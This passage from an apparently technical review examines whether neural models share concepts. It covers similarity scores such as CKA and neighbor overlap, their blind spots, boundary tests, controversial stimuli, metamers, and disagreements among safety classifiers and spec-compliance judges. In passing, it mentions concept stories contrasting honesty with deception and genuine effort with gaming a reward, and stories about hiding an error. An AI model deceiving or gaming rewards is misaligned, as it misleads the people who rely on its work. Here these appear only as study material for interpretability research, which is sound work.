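where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an equivalent description that is easier to picture. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every two inputs' activations. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 when they are proportional.

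*Procrustes similarity* measures how well one set of activations fits the other after the best possible rotation. Once both matrices have mean zero and a total size of 1, the distance is

$$d(X,Y) = \min_Q \|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one model has fewer coordinates, researchers fill the gap with zeros. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, report $1 - d/2$ and describe it as running from 0 to 1. Since $d$ can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, even unrelated activations actually score at least 0.29.

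*Nearest-neighbor overlap* uses only which inputs are close to each other. Let $A_i$ be the $k$ inputs whose activations are most similar to that of input $i$ in the first model, and let $B_i$ be the corresponding set in the second. The overlap for that input is

$$o_i = |A_i \cap B_i| \,/\, k$$

and the score for the two models is the average of $o_i$ over all inputs.

Klabunde and colleagues divide by the size of the union instead of $k$, which gives lower numbers. If two models share five of an input's ten neighbors, the overlap is 0.5 by the formula above and 0.33 by theirs.

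These scores stay the same if we rotate or reflect one model's activations, multiply them all by the same number, or add the same vector to each. This is sensible, because such differences between models are mostly accidents of training. Neighbor overlap also stays the same when distances change but each activation's nearest neighbors do not, for example when two tight clusters move further apart.

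However, all three scores can fall when one direction stretches more than others, although a linear probe can compensate for this exactly. Suppose that two models have the same two independent coordinates with equal variance, except that the second coordinate is ten times as large in model B. Any probe on A has an exact counterpart on B, with a tenth of the weight on that coordinate. But CKA is only

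$$\frac{1 + 10^2}{\sqrt{1+1}\,\sqrt{1+100^2}} \approx 0.71$$

So a mediocre score doesn't show that two models draw different distinctions.

### What a single number can hide

Consider the simplest possible case, in which the whole activation is one number: +1 for toxic comments and −1 for the rest, with half of the comments in each class. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. Now flip the label of 1% of comments in model B, taking half of them from each class. The models' numbers agree on 99% of comments and have opposite signs on 1%, so their correlation is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$ and

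$$\text{CKA} = 0.98^2 \approx 0.96$$

Most researchers would consider a Procrustes similarity of 0.90 an excellent match. But if 2% of the comments are edge cases, and the 1% that the models classify differently are all among them, the models disagree on half of the edge cases.

In this example, the correlation is the same as Cohen's kappa, so CKA does at least measure disagreement about toxicity. It stops doing so when activations have many dimensions. Suppose that they vary along independent directions with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, and that the two models match perfectly on all of these except the toxicity direction $c$, where they are completely unrelated. Then

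$$\text{CKA} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_c^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

With 100 directions of equal variance, CKA is 0.99, even though the models have nothing in common where toxicity is concerned.

Because the variances are squared, CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. Suppose one direction has half the total variance and the other 99 share the rest equally. If the models match on the first direction and are unrelated on the others, CKA is again 0.99. That first direction could represent something as crude as the comment's length or language.

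Differences in threshold don't affect these scores. If two models have identical activations, CKA, Procrustes similarity and neighbor overlap are all 1, even if the models' thresholds are half a standard deviation apart, which can change 19% of labels, as we saw earlier. CKA also subtracts the mean from the activations, so it misses constant shifts. If every comment scores higher on model B than on model A by the same amount, and both models flag scores above zero, B flags more comments but CKA is still 1.

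Neighbor overlap weights every input equally, so it is better at detecting when a model has misplaced one. If B places a sarcastic insult among sincere compliments, most of that comment's neighbors will change. But if this happens to 1% of comments, the average overlap moves by only about two percentage points. The overlap can also miss a disagreement entirely. Both models may place a sarcastic insult next to the same ten sarcastic insults, while one model flags the whole group and the other flags none of it.

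### Correcting for chance

Two sets of completely unrelated activations can have a high CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain why. Take two models with $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1 each and no relationship between the models. Each of the $d^2$ covariances between their coordinates is zero on average, but in a sample of $n$ inputs it is a little above or below zero. CKA squares these errors, so they can't cancel, and their expected sum is $d^2/(n-1)$. Putting this into the formula, with the matching averages for the denominator, gives approximately

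$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 0.5 for models with 1,000 coordinates and 0.8 for models with 4,000. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level because it then depends on the effective number of dimensions. But wider models will still tend to look more alike just because they are wider. Neighbor overlap has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,000 inputs, regardless of the models' width.

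Comparing many layers can also inflate scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They keep the rows of $X$ in place and randomly reorder the rows of $Y$, so that each activation in one model is paired with the activation for some other input in the second model. They compute the score again, repeat this a few hundred times, and take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

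$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if $\tau$, the threshold set from shuffled scores, is 0.80, but 0.81 if $\tau$ is 0.20. When the raw score is the best over many pairs of layers, the method applies each shuffle to all the layers at once and takes the best score from that shuffle, so that $\tau$ accounts for the search over pairs.

This correction is easy to apply, and anyone who reports CKA should probably use it. But passing it only shows that the models' activations are related in some way. Two models that both separate long comments from short ones would pass even if they disagreed about which comments are toxic.

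### Whether capable models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, that AI models' activations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when some models process text and others process images. Their explanation is that the models are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If this is right, we might hope that capable models will also come to share their concepts.

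Gröger and colleagues repeated one of the original tests with calibrated scores, using 1,024 Wikipedia images with their accompanying texts and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Aristotle's work on relations between things.

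A correlation of 0.45 is too large to say that the correction eliminates global convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that CKA is global and depends on the sizes of similarities, while neighbor overlap is local and depends only on which items are near each other. Either difference could explain why the two measures give different results.

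To separate the two, You and colleagues devised a global score that doesn't use distances. For each model, they found the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all the inputs with the least total length, and computed the share of links that two models had in common. After calibration, this share also rose with the models' ability on the same 204 pairs. They conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, but not on distances.

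Much of the tree is local, though. It always links each input to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbors. This may be why the tree score and neighbor overlap ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

The evidence on distances is more useful for our purposes. You and colleagues gave each shared neighbor or link a weight that depends on how well the models agree on its length:

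$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two models' distances, adjusted for overall scale, and $\tau$ now sets how much mismatch to tolerate. Neighbor overlap kept 86% of its unweighted value at $\tau = 1$, 39% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 6% at $\tau = 0.01$, and the tree score fell almost identically. As $\tau$ decreased, the increase in scores with model ability flattened out.

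We would see roughly these three percentages if the logarithms of the distances differed by 0.17 on average, so the distances typically differ by a little under a fifth. This estimate is rough because the scores are calibrated and each comes from the best pair of layers. But it suggests the models agree moderately well on distances and poorly on their exact values. A difference of that size rarely matters for a clear case, but it could easily put a borderline input on the other side of a boundary.

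Each of these pairs consists of a language model and a vision model. Two language models trained on the same text presumably match more closely.

The best evidence for convergence on particular concepts comes from Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write 2 million short stories about 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, or genuine effort and gaming a reward. They then computed a concept vector for each pair in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the mean difference between activations on the two sides' stories.

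Vectors from different models aren't directly comparable, so Scherbakov and colleagues ranked each concept's cosine similarities to the other 1,035 concepts within each model, then compared the rankings between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987, and 90% of concepts had correlations of at least 0.967. Correlations were lowest for procedural concepts, such as finding an exact closed-form solution (0.868), while concepts like active listening were above 0.994. This is much better evidence than a high CKA because it concerns named concepts and holds for nearly all of them.

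The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence about extension because they all read the same stories, and the stories differ a lot between the two sides of a pair. For example, the word "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier that only counts words and two-word phrases could tell the two sides apart with a median AUROC of 0.986. Replacing the 60 most distinctive words changed eight of ten tested vectors very little (cosines of 0.94 to 0.98), so the vectors don't depend on just a handful of words. But any model that represents the general content of the stories might produce similar relations between its vectors. Computing the same table of cosines from word counts alone would show how much of the agreement comes from the stories.

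Much of the structure also comes from a few broad distinctions. In Qwen, six directions account for 64% of the total squared length of the concept vectors, and the largest roughly separates good behavior from bad. Models that agree on these six will have highly correlated cosines even if they differ on finer distinctions.

We can't tell where a concept's boundary is from its position among other concepts. In Qwen, the vector for warmth as opposed to coldness has a cosine of 0.94 with the vector for empathy as opposed to indifference. People can easily think of warm but unempathetic behavior, so two models could both place the concepts this close together and still differ on which replies count as warm. The stories can't reveal such differences because they are clear examples of one side or the other. Scherbakov and colleagues seem right to suggest that one of the three models can stand in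 for the others on broad questions about concept neighborhoods, but this doesn't extend to questions about which inputs fall under a concept.

Similarity scores, like extensions, depend on the range of inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. The scores on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.76 with the scores on another. Pairs of models that score highest on one dataset therefore tend to score high on others, but there are many exceptions, especially with medical images and pictures of aircraft.

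The same study also compared CKA with the difference in the two models' accuracy. On datasets that cover one kind of thing, such as flowers, models with similar activations also had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers a thousand classes of objects, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. Even models with similar accuracy can disagree on many inputs.

### Robust image models

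To see whether similarity scores track agreement, we need studies that measure both in the same models. Klabunde and colleagues did this for image classifiers, to test a claim that *robust* models are all nearly the same inside. Robust models are trained on adversarial images, which have small changes chosen to make the model misclassify them. A parameter $\epsilon$ limits the size of the changes, so training with a larger $\epsilon$ makes the model more robust. Klabunde and colleagues compared up to seven convolutional networks on ImageNet at each of five robustness levels, from $\epsilon = 0$ (ordinary training) to $\epsilon = 3$.

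As robustness increased, the networks' predictions agreed less often, even though their activations in the last layer before the classifier became more similar as measured by CKA, Procrustes similarity, neighbor overlap and a score based on topology.

Agreement fell partly because robust models are less accurate. Ordinary training gave a ResNet-50 an accuracy of 75.8% and a wider version of it 77.0%, while training at $\epsilon = 3$ gave them 62.8% and 66.9%. If their errors were independent and they never made the same mistake, the ordinary pair would agree on 58% of images and the robust pair on only 42%. Klabunde and colleagues show that accuracy differences did not force agreement to be as low as it was. But they note that agreement rose with robustness when they measured it relative to the lowest and highest values possible at each accuracy. So it isn't clear that robust networks disagree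 more than their accuracy would lead us to expect. Still, their predictions did not become nearly identical, as they would have if the networks were all nearly the same.

Klabunde and colleagues split the images by whether two robust networks gave the same prediction, and computed the similarity of their activations for each group. If differences in activations caused the disagreements, similarity should be lower where the networks disagreed. The three global scores were higher there. Neighbor overlap was lower, but the medians differed by less than one neighbor out of ten. The two groups of images may differ in size and variety, which affects global scores, so the higher values are weak evidence. Still, a researcher with only the similarity scores could not have told which images the networks classified differently.

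The remaining possible cause of the disagreement was the final layer, which turns activations into predictions. Klabunde and colleagues removed it from each of the most robust networks and trained a new linear classifier in its place, using the same simple procedure each time. The networks then agreed more often than before, and more often than networks with ordinary training. The exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

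This is the most convincing result in the study because accuracy can't explain it. The new classifiers were less accurate than the old ones, which should have reduced agreement. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from different readouts of similar activations, which Braun and colleagues had shown to be possible in principle. One possible explanation is that a briefly trained classifier relies mainly on the directions with the most variance, which also determine CKA, while the original classifiers also used lower-variance directions that the networks don't share. Klabunde and colleagues did not test this.

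However, the rise in similarity was specific to ImageNet. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, only neighbor overlap increased significantly with robustness.

Klabunde and colleagues also found some evidence for convergence, using *inverted images*. They made these by changing a picture of one class until it produced nearly the same activation in a network as a picture of another class. With a robust network, the result visibly contains features of the second picture, such as a fish's fins and texture, but often not its background. On these images, the networks' predictions did agree more as robustness increased. Robust networks may therefore rely on similar features but weigh them differently when a normal photograph contains many at once.

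### Language models on reasoning problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) did a similar study with 16 language models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For the main analysis, they compared activations at the last token of each problem in all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. For each pair, they then grouped the problems by how the two models had answered.

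| Problems on which the two models | Average CKA, middle layers |
|---|---|
| gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| gave different answers | 0.951 |
| were both right | 0.897 |
| were right in one case and wrong in the other | 0.935 |
| were both wrong | 0.959 |

In 83 of the 91 pairs of models, activations were more similar when the two models' answers differed than when they agreed. Activations were also generally more similar on hard problems. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved.

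Usama and Chang did not correct the CKA values for chance, and the chance level is higher for smaller groups of problems. But this probably doesn't explain the gap in CKA between the problems both models got right and those both got wrong, because the two groups have nearly the same average size. As shares of all problems, their sizes differ by exactly $a + b - 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two models' accuracies. The 14 models have an average accuracy of 50.8%, so the difference averaged over all pairs is only 1.5% of problems, or 12 out of 800.

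The mix of problems is a more serious concern. A math word problem looks very different from a multiple-choice science question, so any language model will give them different activations. One large shared direction can push CKA close to 1 by itself. If the problems with different answers were more evenly spread over the four subjects, their CKA would be higher for that reason alone. Within single subjects, the effect of difficulty was mixed. Hard problems had a higher CKA in science (by 0.110) and on misconceptions (by 0.084), but there was almost no difference for common sense (0.007), and the effect was reversed in mathematics (−0.122).

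Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of hard problems, which makes their activations less distinctive. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, but the correlations were moderate (0.41 to 0.48) and don't establish a cause. They suggest that mathematics is an exception because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work alike. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

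Surprisingly, the study found higher similarity among untrained networks with random weights than among trained models. Average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained models, and neighbor overlap was 0.592 and 0.435. An untrained network has no concept of toxicity or truth, but every such network still tends to give similar activations to texts that share many words. Calibration by shuffling would not remove this similarity, because shuffling destroys the match between inputs that produces it. Comparison with untrained networks is therefore a stricter and more relevant test for using CKA as evidence of shared concepts.

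The result shows that a CKA of 0.86 between two language models, taken alone, is no evidence that they have learned anything in common. A lower CKA after training doesn't necessarily mean that the models' concepts have diverged. Trained models could share many concepts that untrained ones lack and still have a lower CKA if they represent those concepts in directions of different sizes.

The study's CKA scores also vary a lot with the choice of layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They take this as a sign that models read problems similarly but produce answers differently. But elsewhere in the paper, the deep layers have an average CKA of 0.917. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the conclusion is less secure than the gap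 of 0.6 suggests.

They also tested whether models share information about their own correctness. They trained linear probes on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answers were right, then used them to predict whether a second model's answers were right. The probes were correct 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). The paper does not explain how a probe for one model works on another with a different number of coordinates. This transfer is far weaker than what Sadeghi and Becker found for their probes for unknown facts, although accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable.

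Usama and Chang removed from a model's activations the directions that best predicted correctness, then checked whether its answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, which may be a single answer. On a larger set of 60 to 100 problems per model, 5.5% changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it.

That may be true, but removing this information wouldn't necessarily change an answer even in a model that used it. For example, a model could use information about its own uncertainty to set how confidently it phrases a reply, but not to choose between options. The experiment is more informative about how to interpret probes than about whether two models share a concept.

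In both the study of image models and the comparison by answers, the global similarity scores were higher on the inputs that the models classified or answered differently. These results count against trying to find disagreements between two models by looking for inputs on which their activations are less alike.

### Comparing single concepts and single inputs

Some of these problems come from comparing whole layers, so a natural remedy is to compare one concept at a time. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a way to do this for vision models. They take the images that a model assigns to a class, cut them into patches, and break the patches' activations down into ten components, which serve as the model's concepts. Each concept has a strength for every patch. They then predict these strengths from the other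 model's activations with a sparse linear regression. The similarity for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

To check the method, they trained two networks to recognize birds. For the first, they put a pink square on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a duck, so that the network would learn to associate the square with that species. For the second, they put the square on half of the pictures of every species, so that the network would learn to ignore it. The first network had a concept that responded to the pink square, and that concept's similarity to the second network was close to zero. The other two concepts they show from the first network had high similarity to the second.

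Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that judging a concept by the images on which it is strongest, as people often do, can be misleading. Two models can share a concept's top images while its strengths on all the other images are uncorrelated. Regression makes this more likely because it penalizes errors on the largest values most heavily. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also look at the images for which the regression predicted a strength that was much too high or much too low.

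In one example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The prediction of that concept from a small vision transformer was too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people around gym equipment. This is much more informative than a similarity score because it identifies the kinds of images on which the two models' versions of the concept differ. We would like to have the same kind of information about "toxic".

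A further experiment tested whether such mismatches affect what a model does. It replaced the strengths of one concept with the values predicted from the other model, rebuilt the activations, and ran the first model's own classifier on them. Poorer predictions changed more classifications when the concept was important to the classifier, but even poor predictions had little effect when it was unimportant. A low similarity therefore matters only for concepts that the model relies on.

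In comparisons by Kondapaneni and colleagues, most concepts had a correlation above 0.6 with the other model's prediction. A correlation of 0.6 is not very high, since it implies disagreement on about 30% of inputs when scores are normally distributed and thresholds are at the mean. Even a high correlation, like an accurate probe, shows only that the information is available in the second model's activations. Kondapaneni and colleagues see no obstacle to using the method on language models, but did not try it.

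Neighbor overlap is an average of values computed for each input, so models can also be compared on a single input. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han et al., 2026) computed these values for ImageNet pictures in three vision models, using each picture's 50 nearest neighbors. It found that some pictures have much the same neighbors in every model while others do not, and that a small network could predict which from one model's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual overlap was 0.71 to 0.75, and 0.58 when the network predicted the overlap among three other models whose activations it never received.

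So models' disagreements about where to place an input follow a pattern that can be partly predicted from one model's activations. But these disagreements are only weakly related to classification error. On nine other datasets, Ma and colleagues compared each picture's overlap with the error of a linear classifier that used one of the models, CLIP. The average rank correlation between low overlap and high error was 0.18, which means that the picture with lower overlap in a pair had the higher error about 59% of the time. The correlation was strongest for pictures of food (0.32) and weakest for cars and satellite images (0.09). Low overlap could help researchers choose inputs for a boundary test, but they would still have to run both models on those inputs to learn whether the models classify them differently.

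## Evidence from behavioral tests at the concept's boundary

Probes, SAE latents and similarity scores are indirect evidence about which comments two models count as toxic. A *boundary test* directly compares the models' answers on inputs at or near the line between toxic and not toxic. It doesn't require access to activations, so it also works for models available only through an interface. The hard part is finding the inputs, because ordinary data contain few edge cases.

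### Why random inputs reveal little

Suppose that 1% of comments are edge cases, and that two models disagree on 40% of these and on nothing else. A random sample of 1,000 comments will contain about ten edge cases, and the models will disagree on about four of them. Their agreement rate will be about 99.6%, but a sample with four disagreements is plausibly consistent with a true rate of anywhere from one to ten disagreements per 1,000 comments.

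Four disagreements would also be hard to tell from noise. Haiku flagged 22% of comments, and its two runs on the same comments had a kappa of 0.93, which implies that about 24 labels in 1,000 changed between runs. Collecting 300 edge cases by random sampling would take about 30,000 comments, and someone would still have to pick them out.

*Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, July 2026) proposed measuring two models' agreement twice, once on real data and once on points drawn uniformly from the space of possible inputs. In one of its constructed examples, two classifiers were each 94% accurate on the test data but agreed on only 45% of the input space. Their accuracy means they must have agreed on at least 88% of the test data, so nearly all of their disagreement lay where there was little data.

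Santos and colleagues also compared two decision trees, one of them simplified by pruning, on each of 92 datasets. On several datasets, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the real data but less than 30% of the input space. These results probably exaggerate how far two good models differ, because the pruning was the most aggressive available and would often leave a tree that gives nearly every input the same label.

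Two classifiers can also agree on most of the space but disagree more often on the inputs that people care about. In another of their examples, two classifiers agree on 95% of the space but differ in accuracy by 12 percentage points, so they disagree on at least 12% of the test data.

Uniform sampling makes sense for a table with a few columns, but much less sense for text. Almost all random strings of words are gibberish, and moderators don't need to know whether two models agree on those. Someone has to find or write the edge cases instead.

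### Graded series and minimal edits

*Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a language model's boundary as the set of prompts for which at least two responses tie for the most likely, and warns that computing this set may be impossible in practice. For a yes-or-no question, however, the boundary is just the set of inputs for which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and researchers can search for points on it.

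One way to test the boundary is to write a series of comments that get slightly harsher at each step, for example from "I disagree with your article" to an open insult. If model A starts flagging at step 40 of 100 and model B at step 55, they disagree on the 15 comments in between. If each model's label changes only once, repeated halving finds the change in seven queries. But a model may switch back and forth, so it is safer to have it label every step. The size of each step is also arbitrary, so disagreement on 15% of the series doesn't mean disagreement on 15% of real comments.

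A grid can vary several features at once, unlike a series, which varies one at a time. A grid of comments, for example, could vary how harsh the comment is, whom it addresses and whether the harsh words are a quotation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) used tables containing every possible combination of values for a set of numerical and ordered features, and turned each row into text with a template. Asking a model about every row maps its boundary exactly within the grid. If two models labeled the same grid, their agreement rate would be Santos and colleagues' uniform measure applied to meaningful text.

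*Minimal edits* change one detail of an input. Some should change the label, and others, like Yue and Vance's swap of "they" for "you", should not. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, covering 521 concepts in 17 languages. One sentence in each pair is true, such as "A toaster is used for heating food". The other swaps in an unrelated concept, such as a wren, or a similar one, such as a coffee maker. Llama-3.1-8B did well on the pairs with unrelated concepts and markedly worse on those with similar concepts.

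He and colleagues suggest that models may rely on conspicuous cues instead of "true conceptual reasoning". The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because closer comparisons are harder for anyone. But it shows that a test with only wrens would miss most of a model's mistakes. Two models could score almost perfectly on such a test and still disagree about coffee makers.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found that models are unreliable at writing the edits themselves. When a model proposes an edit that is meant to be just enough to change its answer, the edit may leave the answer unchanged or be much larger than necessary. Testers should therefore run every edit through both models before relying on it, whoever wrote it.

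### Inputs chosen or built to divide two models

Another approach is to search for disagreements directly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Controversial Stimuli*. They wanted to know which networks recognize images most like people do, but the networks agreed on almost all ordinary test images, so the researchers generated images on which two networks would confidently disagree.

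For two networks A and B and two classes, say 7 and 3, they gave an image $x$ the score

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\; 1-p_A(3\mid x),\; p_B(3\mid x),\; 1-p_B(7\mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if model A detects a 7 and no 3 while model B detects a 3 and no 7. The search started from random noise, adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score, and accepted images that reached 0.75.

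The first experiment compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of networks, along with 100 ordinary digits. The second experiment compared seven networks trained on small photographs of objects, using 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. It ran twice with new controversial images, on 60 people in total.

Many images that two conventionally trained networks classified differently looked meaningless to people. The networks that best predicted people's ratings overall also model what images of each class look like. However, no network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. The ranking of networks also depended on the choice of images, since on ordinary digits the conventional networks predicted ratings better than the network that was best overall.

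We don't need human raters to compare two models. A single controversial input shows that their extensions differ, provided the disagreement persists when the models are run again. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the extensions match, because the search can get stuck, as it did here for some pairs of digits.

Both networks classify these inputs confidently, so each image lies well inside the class for one network and well outside it for the other. A search limited to inputs near A's boundary could miss such disagreements entirely.

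The main limitation is that optimized inputs may be unnatural. If A classifies a patch of noise as a 7 and B classifies it as a 3, their concepts have different extensions over all possible images, but the networks may still agree on every digit anyone has written.

This problem is easier to limit with text. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) looked for pairs of sentences that two language models rank in opposite order by probability. It either picked the sentences from a corpus or repeatedly modified natural ones. For toxicity, one could start with real comments, change one word at a time to widen the gap between two models' scores, and discard anything that no longer reads like a comment.

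Controversial inputs, which are optimized to make models disagree, can reveal differences between models that carefully chosen ordinary inputs do not. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), Golan, Guo and colleagues compared six networks' measures of how different two faces look with the judgments of 90 people. No network matched those judgments significantly better than all the others when the faces were random or spread evenly from identical to very different, but one did when the faces were optimized. The paper describes such stimuli as a "magnifying glass", so the size of the differences they reveal should not be taken as the size of the differences on ordinary inputs.

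For the same reason, we can't use inputs selected because two models disagreed on them to estimate how often the models disagree. To estimate that rate, we need to choose inputs by a rule that ignores the models' labels, such as "compliments that contain a slur". A search for disagreements can suggest a rule. For example, *PromptSplit* (2026) is a method for finding the categories of prompt on which two generative models respond differently, and we could then write new prompts in those categories.

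### Inputs that one model cannot tell apart

*Metamers* are physically different stimuli that a system responds to in the same way. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated them for neural networks. They took a natural image, recorded a network's activations at one layer, and adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same activations there. Later layers receive only these activations, so the network must classify the two images in nearly the same way. They kept a generated image only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random image pairs matched each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original.

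Suppose the original is a photograph of a dog. Its metamer belongs to network A's extension of "dog", whatever it looks like. If network B does not classify the metamer as a dog, the two extensions differ on that image. The test uses A's activations to build the metamer, but needs only B's classification of it.

Feather and colleagues first asked people to sort metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. People recognized metamers from early layers, which look much like the originals. Recognition fell almost to chance for the last layers, where many metamers look like noise. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, when people had to identify which of 793 words was spoken.

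Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognizable to the other networks, as they were to people. Across sets of metamers, recognition by other networks correlated closely with recognition by people. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that affect other networks and people. Metamers from networks made robust by adversarial training were more recognizable to both people and other networks.

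Building a metamer for several networks at once also helps. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) switched between networks every few steps of the optimization and obtained natural-looking, recognizable images even from late layers. The invariances that the networks share therefore seem closer to people's than any single network's are.

Metamers have the same weakness as controversial images when used to test for a shared extension, because most of them are far from any photograph. Passing the test is also weak evidence. Feather and colleagues point out that a system that copies its input would pass, since its only metamer for an image is the image itself. A's metamers can only reveal distinctions that B makes and A does not, so a full comparison needs B's metamers as well. The method doesn't apply directly to text, because a word, unlike a pixel,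 can't be adjusted by a tiny amount.

### Safety classifiers on borderline content

Several recent studies compare language models on borderline content that people might post. The models disagree substantially, even when they were built for the same job.

Some boundary tests use hateful statements that contain no hateful words. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", but OLMo-2-7B did not. Two dedicated safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items, so they must have disagreed on at least 15.7% of those items, and possibly on many more.

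Giving models the same written definition doesn't remove such differences. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, to Llama 4 and to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from the same family. Llama Guard often passed targeted insults and profanities, although the policy defines them as rude. It also judged some nudity to be non-explicit and marked it safe.

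*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three safety classifiers on a large set of sentences. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30. On the 257,210 sentences that no simpler filter had flagged, the strictest classifier flagged 10,800 and the most lenient flagged 3,921. These counts imply that the two agreed on at least 94% of the sentences, but that both flagged at most 36% of the sentences that either one flagged.

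Developers sometimes create such differences deliberately. As *ExpGuard* (2026) explains, Aegis-Guard comes in two versions, both fine-tuned from Llama Guard on the same dataset. One treats content labeled "needs caution" as unsafe and the other as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that safety policies also vary between benchmarks. Some accept a borderline prompt on the assumption that the model will answer it safely.

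The most informative study for our purposes tests a different concept, compliance with a set of rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and being honest. They scored how strongly the responses of 12 models favored each value. More than 70,000 of the requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

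Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses.

These numbers suggest that Claude wasn't simply stricter than o3. If it were, it would have flagged every response that o3 flagged, and the two would have disagreed on only 12.6% of responses, but they disagreed on 32.5%. If the agreement figures treat "non-compliant" and "ambiguous" alike, as the flag rates do, Claude alone flagged 22.5% of all responses, and o3 alone flagged 9.9%. A difference in threshold can't explain disagreement in both directions.

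The judges' reasons suggest that they applied different rules for what counts as accurate. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude flagged it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. A test with only true and false statements would not have revealed this difference.

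### Scoring agreement on edge cases

Equal accuracy on edge cases does not show that two models share a concept's extension. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) derives limits on how much a language model can disagree with a version of itself compressed to save memory. Under these limits, the two could each be right on 80% of edge cases and still disagree on as many as 40% of them.

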